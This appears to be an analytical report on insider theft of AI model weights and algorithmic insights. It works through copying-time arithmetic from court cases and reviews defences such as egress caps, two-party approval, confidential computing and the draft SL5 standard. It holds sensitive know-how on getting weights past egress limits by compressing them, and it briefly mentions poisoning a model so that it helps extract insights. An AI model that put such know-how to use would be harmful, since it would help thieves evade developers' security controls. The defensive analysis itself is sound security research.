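The cases differ a great deal in size, and the largest file counts do not have the strongest proof.

| Case | Means | Amount and time | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghandali and Khosravi | Phone camera | More than 800 photographs on one laptop; about 24 taken in 45 minutes | Indictment |
| Chen | Camera and personal hard drive | More than 2,000 files | Criminal complaint |
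| Levandowski | Memory card | More than 14,000 files (9.7 GB); card connected for about eight hours | Civil complaint; his plea admitted thousands of downloads |
| Tan | Thumb drive | Hundreds of files, shortly before he resigned | Guilty plea |
| Xiang | Memory card | One algorithm | Guilty plea |
| Gong | Personal storage devices | More than 3,600 files within a few months | Guilty plea |
| Luo | Storage device | Nearly 18,000 files in about three days | Civil complaint |
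| Zhang | Wireless transfer to a laptop | About 24 GB | Criminal complaint; he later pleaded guilty to theft |
| Liu | Continued access after leaving | Dozens of files over several weeks | Civil complaint |

Only the Levandowski and Zhang rows give a size in bytes. Court papers usually give the number of files or pages instead, because lawyers and juries care about a document's contents and value.

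A photograph's size in bytes is also misleading, because most of the data records what the screen looked like rather than the text on it. At about 3 megabytes each, 800 phone photographs come to 2.4 gigabytes, a good part of the size of Levandowski's download. But a screen full of text holds perhaps 3,000 characters, or about 3 kilobytes, so the text in all 800 pictures would come to about 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the size of the images. A diagram may carry more information than a page of text, but the camera can record only what the screen shows.

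Photography is also slow, because someone has to display and photograph each page. The phone in the Ghandali case took about 32 pictures an hour on the night before the flight. At that pace, photographing 14,000 files would take more than 430 hours, even if each file filled only one screen. A faster photographer would need less time, but the work would still grow with every page. Copying to a drive only requires a person to select a folder and wait, and Levandowski would not have had to open the files.

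As with Ding's screenshots, these limits hardly matter for a few pages of chip design. Sound recording is similarly limited to what people say within the microphone's range. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

A drive, like a cloud account, can hold files that no person could read. An insider at a computer that can open a file can copy it exactly to the drive if the employer's controls allow the transfer and the file fits.

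## How long would each method take to copy a weight file?

A 1 TB weight file would take about 38 years to photograph from a screen, about 22 hours to upload over a 100-megabit connection, and less than three hours to copy to an ordinary portable drive. Open-weight models have published files that show their exact size, but every size given for the leading closed models is an estimate.

### How large are weight files in 2026?

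In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company described it as the world's largest open-weight system, with performance approaching that of Anthropic's frontier model Fable, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Ten days later, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The weights take up 1.56 TB, according to software developer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

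Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, fewer than Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but its full-precision file is about three times as large because it uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists a 4-bit format, which is half a byte. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide from an open-source project for running models, gives the size of Qwen3.8 at several levels of precision, so readers can check the formula of parameters times bytes per parameter against real files.

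| Model and version | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size by the formula | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 0.96 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |
| Qwen3.8, 16-bit | 2.4 trillion | 2 | 4.8 TB | 4.89 TB |
| Qwen3.8, 8-bit | 2.4 trillion | 1 | 2.4 TB | 2.50 TB |
| Qwen3.8, 4-bit (AMD format) | 2.4 trillion | 0.5 | 1.2 TB | 1.59 TB |
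| Qwen3.8, 4-bit (NVIDIA format) | 2.4 trillion | 0.5 | 1.2 TB | 1.45 TB |

(The vLLM guide uses tebibytes, which are about 10 percent larger than terabytes. The table converts them.)

The formula works well at 16 and 8 bits but underestimates at 4 bits, by about a quarter in the worst case. This is because developers usually leave some weights in a "4-bit" file at higher precision, and the file must also include scaling factors for converting the rounded numbers back into usable values.

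Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the Kimi K2 download at 958.52 GB and thought it might be the largest open-weight model ever released. A year later, Kimi K3 had 2.8 times as many parameters, but its file was only about 1.6 times as large because Moonshot stored each parameter in roughly half the space. RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially after 2024, and they have, but file size can grow much more slowly than parameter count.

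Other recent releases fall in the same range. The French company Mistral published the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model in October, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3.

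The file sizes of closed models can't be checked this way, and the estimate RAND used for GPT-4 is for a model from 2023. If Kimi K3 comes close to the best closed models in performance, one or a few terabytes is a reasonable guess for their files too. But performance also depends on training data and methods, so a closed model could be several times larger or smaller than an open one of similar ability.

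### Copying 1 TB

A 1 TB file is a convenient example because Kimi K2 is almost exactly that size. Copying time is proportional to file size, so Kimi K3 would take 1.56 times as long by any of these methods, and the 16-bit version of Qwen3.8 nearly five times as long.

The calculation assumes that the insider can already open the file, that nothing blocks or slows the copying, and that it runs day and night at a constant speed. Those assumptions all favour the insider, so the results are closer to minimum times than to predictions.

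**Photographs.** Suppose each photograph captures 5,000 readable characters, each character represents one byte of the file, and the photographer takes ten pictures a minute.

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 5,000 bytes per photograph = 200 million photographs

200 million photographs ÷ 10 per minute = 20 million minutes ≈ 38 years

An ordinary screen of text holds perhaps 3,000 characters, and writing out a byte in readable digits usually takes at least two characters, so the real number of photographs would be higher. Someone working eight hours a day would need 114 years to finish. At the pace prosecutors allege in the Ghandali case, about 32 photographs an hour, the job would take roughly 700 years without a break.

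At 3 megabytes each, 200 million photographs would take up 600 TB, or 600 times the size of the original file. Software would then have to read the numbers from every picture and put them in the right order.

**Documents.** Linwei Ding uploaded 1,255 documents in just under a year. Rounding to 1,000 files a year and assuming 1 MB per file gives 1 GB a year, so 1 TB would take 1,000 years. Assuming 1 MB per page instead, for 14,000 pages, reduces this to about 71 years. Even if he had uploaded 129 new 1 MB files every day, as many as in his first upload, he would have needed 21 years.

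These figures measure how quickly Ding gathered material by hand, not the speed of his connection. The final upload was a small part of the work and could have handled much larger files.

**Uploads.** A 1 TB file contains 8 trillion bits, at eight bits per byte. Uploading it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s).

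Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. At 20 Mbit/s, uploading a 1 TB file would take 4.6 days. The cloud account also needs 1 TB of free space, which usually requires a paid plan, and the service may limit how much a customer can upload in a day.

Email is much less suited to copying a weight file, although Xiaoqing Zheng used it to send himself General Electric files. At 25 MB per message, a common limit, 1 TB would take 40,000 messages, or about four weeks at one message a minute.

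**Drives.** A portable hard drive that writes 100 megabytes per second (MB/s) would take about 2.8 hours to copy 1 TB. A fast solid-state drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) would take about 17 minutes. Drives that hold several terabytes fit in a pocket, and some memory cards the size of a fingernail now hold 1 TB.

The computer that holds the weights also has to read them at that speed. This is unlikely to be a problem on the machines that run large models, since they load the whole file every time they start. The vLLM guide reports loading a 1.45 TB copy of Qwen3.8 from shared storage in 306 seconds, or about 4.7 GB/s. At that speed, 1 TB takes three and a half minutes. Moving terabytes is therefore routine inside a data centre, though it would be very unusual on an engineer's laptop.

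The next table lists these times alongside amounts from the court cases. It also includes a wireless transfer between laptops, the method Xiaolang Zhang used at Apple, assuming a speed of 50 MB/s.

| Method | Assumed speed | Time for 1 TB | Amount in a court case | Basis for the amount | 1 TB is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of text | 5,000 characters each, ten a minute | 38 years | Ghandali and Khosravi: about 2.4 MB of text in 800 photographs | Indictment for the count; size estimated | 420,000 times |
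| Documents gathered one by one | 1,000 a year, 1 MB each | 1,000 years | Ding: up to about 14 GB | Government page estimate; size estimated generously | 71 times |
| Upload of code | 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s | 22 hours to 2.2 hours | Cao: about 3 GB | Civil complaint for the count; size estimated | 330 times |
| Upload of code | 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s | 22 hours to 2.2 hours | Aleynikov: about 32 MB | Prosecutors' figure | 31,000 times |
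| Drive or memory card | 100 MB/s to 1 GB/s | 2.8 hours to 17 minutes | Levandowski: 9.7 GB | Civil complaint | 100 times |
| Wireless transfer to a laptop | 50 MB/s | 5.6 hours | Zhang: about 24 GB | Criminal complaint, according to news reports | 42 times |

None of these people took close to 1 TB. For uploads and drives, though, the amounts taken are weak evidence of how much the method could have copied, because the insiders wanted documents, designs and code, which are small. At 100 MB/s, a laptop could copy 2.9 TB in the eight hours that Levandowski's memory card was allegedly in his, if the card had the space. Insiders in other settings have taken terabytes.

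Photography, by contrast, is limited by its speed. To photograph 1 TB in a month, someone would have to take 77 pictures a second continuously. Even with better equipment or a few helpers, this would be too slow. Copying text into notes would also take too long. Finishing in a month would mean producing about 33,000 documents of 1 MB every day, compared with Ding's 1,255 in a year. Any method that depends on a person reading or selecting what appears on a screen can be ruled out for a file this large.

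The size of a weight file does not by itself rule out bulk uploads or drives. An upload at 100 Mbit/s would take most of a day, giving the employer time to notice it, and an egress limit could stretch it to months. A drive needs less time but has to be connected to a machine that can read the weights. A company still has to create and maintain these defences, though the size of the file makes them easier to build, as RAND argued.

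### Would a smaller file change the answer?

An insider might need to copy less than 1 TB if the target is a smaller model, a lower-precision copy of a large one, or only part of the weights.

In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest Chinese open model released had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (腾讯科技 [Tencent Technology], 2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's figures. In five of those months, the largest original open model from an American company had fewer than 130 billion parameters.

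At one byte each, 130 billion parameters take up 130 GB. Someone could upload that in about three hours at 100 Mbit/s, or copy it to a drive in about 22 minutes at 100 MB/s. Photographing it would still take five years. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, the same as the generous estimate for Ding's uploads and less than Zhang's 24 GB. So insiders have probably already moved enough data to hold a small language model. Photographing the 14 GB file would still take 2.8 million photographs, or more than six months of continuous work.

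Photography looks possible only for very small models. A camera taking ten pictures a minute for eight hours a day would collect 24 MB daily, or less than 9 GB a year. At that rate, copying a model with 1.5 billion parameters at half a byte each would take about a month. Models of that size are far from the frontier, and anyone can download similar ones for free.

Lower precision makes a bigger difference to the size of a large model. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 in NVIDIA's format is about 3.4 times smaller than the 16-bit original in vLLM's list, which cuts the upload at 100 Mbit/s from about four and a half days to 32 hours. The 4-bit copy is also easier to run afterwards, since the guide recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors for it and 24 for the 16-bit version.

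A thief who takes a smaller version of a model can lose very little performance on benchmarks. NVIDIA (2026) made a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8, which it describes as about 2.5 times smaller than the original, and compared the two on six benchmarks. The copy scored slightly higher on five, probably by chance. On the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 40.6 percent, compared with 41.4 percent for the original.

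This saving is not available for every model. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 for the 4-bit format and published it in that format, so its 1.56 TB already includes most of the benefit. Rounding the numbers much further would reduce quality more. Even with a 3.4-fold reduction, photography is far too slow, since the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 would take 55 years instead of 186.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reported shrinking model weights by 16 to 100 times, much more than ordinary rounding does, with little loss in quality. However, they tested the restored models only at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

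Partial copies are harder to assess because their value depends on which weights are missing. Kimi K3's file averages about 17 GB for each of its 93 layers. A transfer the size of Zhang's would capture fewer than two layers, and the model would not work without the rest.

Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. Each of these layers has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token, alongside two that it always uses. The model uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, or less than 4 percent. Copying only the parameters used for one token, about 58 GB, would not be enough, because the selection changes from token to token and a long answer uses many more experts than a single word does.

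Removing some experts can still leave a usable model. The vLLM guide includes a version of Qwen3.8 that the software company Red Hat reduced in this way to 1.14 TB, about 21 percent less than the ordinary 4-bit copy. Someone had to decide which experts the model could best do without, whereas a transfer that stops partway leaves whichever files came first. Even the reduced version would take about 25 hours to upload at 100 Mbit/s, or a little over three hours to copy to a drive at 100 MB/s.

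## What can these methods still take from an AI company?

A rival might pay a great deal for a page of text describing a new training technique. The page takes up about 3 kilobytes, and a 1 TB weight file is more than 300 million times larger. An insider could upload the page, photograph it, carry it out on a drive, or describe the technique in conversation, which would leave no file behind.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such techniques and design know-how algorithmic insights. Some insights, such as a better way to clean data or a new architecture, concern training. Others improve a model after its main training or make a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes raw training data, general knowledge that is public, and model weights.

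Even the larger insights fit in small files. An insight may be a tuning trick explained in a few sentences, or a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. The 500,000 lines of Goldman Sachs code that Sergey Aleynikov copied took up about 32 MB, so 50,000 lines would take up about 3 MB, the size of one phone photograph.

The study found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Such a compact idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, according to the experts RAND consulted.

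### How RAND studied leaks of know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but much of its evidence comes from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts in security and AI took part, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time. They answered yes or no on whether each attack vector was feasible and whether defenders could counter it. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores, then compared attackers' capabilities with the strength of the defences to see where a proposed security level was too weak or too strong. They also held follow-up interviews and searched the literature for real incidents.

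The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, six more than RAND's 2024 list for model weights. Five of the additions involve people or surveillance: former employees, drawing information out of staff in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, spying from outside the building, and spying from inside it. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later helps an attacker extract insights.

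Most of the older copying methods also apply to insights, and some matter much more for insights than for weights. For example, a screen may show everything worth stealing to someone after an insight, while someone stealing weights might watch a screen to learn how a system works but would still have to get the file out.

The experts rated human routes as highly feasible for all five of RAND's attacker classes. The weakest class, OC1, is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and a budget of up to $1,000. That person could hardly break into a well-defended data centre, but could listen to an employee who says too much at a conference. According to the study, the routes open to every class need little skill from the attacker and succeed mainly because the defender's staff make mistakes or its procedures are weak. Its examples include former employees and social engineering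 (tricking people into giving up information or access). This explanation fits careless talk by employees better than it fits bribery and extortion, which are also human routes.

These are judgements, like RAND's 2024 ratings, rather than counts of incidents. Incidents would be hard to count because a company's software can log an upload but not what an engineer says in a private conversation.

A company's own AI tools may make the problem worse. The study warns that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The employee might not know it was restricted.

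### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. This is not a trade-secret charge, and it carries up to five years in prison. The details of his conduct below are allegations.

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Alfozan, the accused employee, had no authority to use the room. The room had no security camera, so OpenAI added one, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet and a similar recorder inside. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI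 fired him.

Prosecutors quoted in Ortutay and Marcelo's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) said company leaders typically used the conference room to meet government officials and other executives, and discussed proprietary research there. Linwei Ding copied documents that his job at Google allowed him to read, whereas Alfozan, if the allegations are true, used his access to the building to listen to conversations that his job did not entitle him to hear.

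OpenAI said early on that it had "no indications" at that time of Alfozan improperly accessing or taking model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover other documents or speech. In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many involving "what may be trade secrets" (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot, *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released*, 2026). Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

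Prosecutors date the recordings to "throughout September", but the device had been behind the television for only several days when OpenAI found it. Some of the recordings therefore probably came from somewhere else. If they were on his own computer, OpenAI could not regain control of them by removing the recorder from the conference room.

It remains unclear who the recordings were for. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan and repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture. They also say a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. Alfozan's lawyers said the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he had bought their original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging.

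Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan on 19 October but ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

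The defence had told the judge that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. The prosecutors' claim about the recordings is consistent with that admission, because a recording of a secret does not by itself prove the intent required for theft.

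### Files from xAI and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had worked on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had accepted a job at OpenAI. The complaint alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system shortly before he resigned, and that he later admitted to xAI that he had taken files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, without deciding whether he had stolen trade secrets.

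xAI claimed that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars in research and years of engineering. A company suing over its secrets has an obvious reason to value them highly, and a competitor would have to understand and use the files to save anything like that much. xAI also sued OpenAI separately. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file a revised version.

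OpenAI has itself accused a former employee of sending more than 100 files to personal accounts. The files allegedly concerned the consumer device at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with Apple. Apple says its own review did not support the claim. The companies are opponents in court, so neither statement is independent evidence. But the accusation illustrates that an AI company now has ordinary product designs to lose as well as models.

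### What would a rival gain?

Stolen weights give a rival a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that the rival can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further for a particular purpose. An insight doesn't immediately provide a working model, but the rival can apply it to one model after another.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Although the core techniques would not have given a rival a model to deploy, a rival that stole them before they were published could have used them to make every language model it trained more useful, including models much better than any it could have stolen at the time.

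The study cites an estimate that gives a rough idea of the money involved. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If a rival's methods are *t* months behind and it steals everything needed to catch up, then

share of training compute saved = 1 − 2^(−t/8)

A rival eight months behind would save half the cost of a training run. One a year behind would save about 65 percent, cutting a $100 million training run to about $35 million. These savings are close to a best case for the thief, because one document or overheard meeting would supply only some of a year's improvements, and some of those might not suit the rival's own systems. The estimate also covers only the years up to 2023, so the current rate may be quite different.

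The same trend reduces the value of stolen weights. If methods keep improving at that rate, an honest competitor could match the stolen model after eight months with half the original computing power. Insights also go out of date. According to the study, some give an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain valuable for years, depending on how soon someone else finds the same technique or a better one.

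A rival also needs the means to use what it has stolen. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading American models on several benchmarks. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief without machines, data and engineers could make little direct use of a good training method, but could still sell it to someone who had them.

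The different kinds of secret therefore suit different thieves:

| What the rival obtains | What it can do with it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run and adapt an existing model | Machines with enough memory, and software that fits the model's architecture |
| Training code | Reuse a tested version of the owner's methods | Data, computing power, and engineers to adapt the code to its own systems |
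| A training method | Improve the models it trains | Data, computing power, and engineers to write and test the code |
| A chip design | Skip some of the design work | A manufacturer, and software for the finished chip |

Chip designs probably take a thief the longest to put to use. The expert witnesses at Ding's trial disagreed about how much of Google's system anyone could have rebuilt from the documents he took. Code is useful sooner because a computer can run it, but it may rely on other internal software the thief doesn't have.

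A thief who took the weights without the code and methods would also struggle to build the next version of the model, because the file contains the results of training but no record of the data or the failed experiments. This limitation is easy to overstate, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them. A thief could also use the model's answers to train another model, or use a model that is good at programming to work on its successor.

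### The case for worrying more about insights, and the case for weights

Insights are much easier for an insider to take than weights. Many employees need insights to do their jobs, and any of the methods in the court papers can move them. An employee who has learned a technique can also take it to a new job without copying anything, which is impossible with weights. A former employer may sue, but it cannot delete what the person knows, and it is often hard to distinguish a secret from an engineer's general skill.

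The accusations so far also suggest that insights are a likely target. Ding took technical documents, and the allegations against Li and Alfozan concern company files and recorded conversations. All three were engineers, and each had either founded a company, accepted a job at a competitor or, according to prosecutors, received approaches from a foreign venture. A competitor with its own data centres might well prefer a method it could keep using over a copy of a model that would soon be out of date.

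The strongest argument for focusing on weights is the damage a single theft could do. One file contains the combined result of a developer's data, computing power and insights, and a thief can use it without understanding any of them. Weights are therefore useful to far more people than insights are, including criminal groups that could never train a frontier model. Such a group could remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the developer could not switch off the copy. Insights, by contrast, often become public anyway, when developers publish them or competitors discover them independently.

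Insights therefore seem the greater risk when an employee leaves for a capable competitor, as in most of the cases. Weights are the greater risk if the concern is misuse by someone who could not have built the model. RAND's study does not rank the two or try to measure the harm from particular thefts. It says a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth security level and its insights only at the second if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

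Disruption to research is another reason to make that choice. The study's main defence for insights is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels, this could involve isolated workplaces and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers make progress partly by talking to one another, so these rules could slow the work that produces new insights. Strict controls on a weight file cause much less disruption, since few employees need to copy it.

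## What stands between an employee and the weights?

An employee who could read a 1 TB weight file on a machine with a fast connection or a free port could copy it in hours. Most people at an AI company could not do this. Whether anyone could depends on who can read the file and how much data can leave the system that holds it. These conditions matter more than whether the employee uses a cloud account or a drive.

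### Who can read the file?

Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, a company keeps weights only on servers, so an employee would first have to copy the file to another device. The rule gives little protection if employees can download files to their laptops, as Waymo alleged Anthony Levandowski did.

A company can also give fewer people permission to read the file. The number can be far lower than the 160,000 people who, according to Linwei Ding's lawyers, could open many of the documents he took. Suppose each person with read access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* such people,

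chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

For 1,000 people this is about 9.5 percent, and for 20 people about 0.2 percent. The rate is invented. The real benefit of limiting access to fewer people is probably smaller, because an intelligence service could concentrate on recruiting one of the 20. Shortening access helps in a similar way. Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with only temporary access, limited to the permissions the work requires.

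Staff without read access to the weights can still query a model through an interface. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the company's latest risk report. The key let them query models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic said that no one had accessed any weights.

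Some work does need the weights themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, lists training, fine-tuning, running the model, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). An interface for this work has to be restrictive, because researchers who can run any code they like next to the weights more or less have read access, whatever their formal permissions. The draft therefore bans interactive coding on the systems that hold the most sensitive weights, and requires developers to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs there.

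### A second person's approval

Under two-party authorisation, no one can reach a sensitive asset without a second person's approval. A company can enforce this with an approval system, or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it. The rule would have been unworkable for the documents Ding took, because engineers open pages like those all day. It is more practical for weights because far fewer people have a good reason to request access to them.

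The second person has to be independent and actually review each request, though. Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali and her sister Soroor both took files while they worked at Google in 2022, so a colleague may be a relative and an accomplice. The US standards agency NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and Thiergart and colleagues adopt this guidance. Approvers may also get used to clicking "yes" without reviewing the request.

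Even a careful approver will grant access to an engineer who has a legitimate reason to work on the weights, and the engineer could then misuse it. At that point the company depends on limits on what data can leave its systems.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

Under an egress limit, the minimum time to remove a file is

days needed = file size ÷ daily cap

With a cap of 10 GB a day, a 1 TB file takes at least 100 days to transfer, even on a fast connection. The cap averages about 0.93 Mbit/s, less than a thousandth of the capacity of a 1 Gbit/s line. Cloud uploads, emails and transfers to an outside server all cross the same boundary, so each would take at least 100 days.

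A cap on network traffic does not slow down someone who copies the weights to a drive connected to a machine inside the boundary, so the company also has to block or control the ports on its machines and restrict who can reach the machines.

Legitimate traffic also uses part of the allowance. If ordinary work sends out 8 GB of the 10 GB each day, a thief has 2 GB left and needs 500 days. Taking more would disrupt other people's work, which would probably attract attention. If the company notices on day 50 of a 100-day transfer, the thief has only half the file, which would not run.

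The next table applies the formula to some of the files from the earlier comparison of copying times. Its last two rows use the range of 16 to 100 times that Brown and colleagues reported for extreme compression of weights.

| File | At 1 GB a day | At 10 GB a day | At 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 2.7 years | 100 days | 10 days |
| Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 4.3 years | 156 days | 16 days |
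| Qwen3.8, 16-bit (4.89 TB) | 13 years | 489 days | 49 days |
| 1 TB compressed 16 times | 63 days | 6 days | 15 hours |
| 1 TB compressed 100 times | 10 days | 1 day | 2.4 hours |

The main weakness in this arithmetic is that a thief could compress the weights before copying them. It is uncertain whether Brown and colleagues' compression method would preserve the quality of a model with a trillion parameters, which is far larger than any they tested. If it did, a cap of 10 GB a day would delay a thief by days rather than months. A developer would be wise to base the cap on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model rather than the size of the stored file.

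### Keeping the weights encrypted during use

A developer can encrypt weights in storage and while they move between machines, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Someone who administers the machine may then be able to read them from its memory.

Confidential computing closes much of this gap by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. Another system releases the decryption key only after checking a signed record of what software the hardware is running, a step called attestation. An employee who copied the stored file would have a terabyte of encrypted data without the key. RAND recommended this approach for weights in 2024.

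Thiergart and colleagues say current chips fall short of what the highest security level would require. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, memory protection depends partly on a separate central processor, so the AI chip doesn't fully control it. The commercial products also don't promise to resist physical attacks, and they can't stop someone from combining permitted operations into one that leaks data. Chipmakers need years to design the missing protections, so developers have to request them long before buying the chips.

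Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets, lists a study of using confidential computing throughout model research and development among several candidate projects in February 2026. The two projects Anthropic started by April were on other subjects.

### What does the SL5 standard ask for?

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, published its non-binding draft in March 2026. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It is planning for attacks by states, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the contributors, though they do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

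It would have a developer keep its most sensitive weights in small isolated systems called Weight Enclaves, inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave would sit in a single building, and hardware would cap the rate at which data can flow out of it. The proposal uses hardware because such a cap should hold even if nobody detects the theft, and an attacker who controlled the software could not simply raise it.

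Under the draft, companies choose their own cap, which must make theft of their model infeasible within an acceptable time. Thiergart and colleagues state that this approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it isn't, a company needs other controls.

The assumption holds only if legitimate traffic is small compared with the size of the weights. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so a cap of 10 GB a day allows roughly 2.5 billion tokens. Ten thousand AI agents that each sent out 100,000 tokens a day would use 4 GB, which is within the cap. A public service that sent its customers a trillion tokens a day would need 4 TB, the size of four copies of a 1 TB model. A cap high enough to allow that traffic could not prevent theft of the weights by limiting volume alone.

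This is less damaging to the draft than it looks, because the draft's network is designed for a company that uses its best models internally, mainly to automate AI research. The network has no public-facing systems. The draft also suggests ways to send out less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only the results.

Better compression of the outputs would allow a lower cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers succinctly and then compressed the rewritten text to about 3 percent of the original size. At that ratio, the public service's 4 TB a day would shrink to 120 GB. A thief who used the whole allowance could still take 1 TB in just over eight days, so compression would slow theft from a large public service but not prevent it.

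Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave the large model's system. On the easier benchmarks, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. However, much of this improvement came from the small model's extra reasoning. When it answered its own questions, it recovered 19 percent of such problems on a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 23 percent with the large model's help. On competition problems, it did better without the large model. Ten bits are therefore a poor substitute for the large model's full answers on hard problems.

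The draft requires transfers too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media, so someone will sometimes carry a drive full of weights between buildings. The encryption and the two-party rule then have to protect the weights in place of the cap. At least one of the two people who authorise an operation on weights must hold the company's highest internal clearance, and two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet such people well enough to guard against a state, and list government involvement as an open question.

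### What do the companies say they have in place?

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. It introduced the third, ASL-3, alongside its Claude Opus 4 model (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The level applies to models that could significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls on weights. The first two are limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments and a requirement that a second employee approve access to weights. Another stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic also allows only approved software on employees' devices, separates its networks, and monitors them centrally for unusual activity. The August report lists the same ten controls, according to rud.is. Neither list gives the maximum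 rate at which data can leave.

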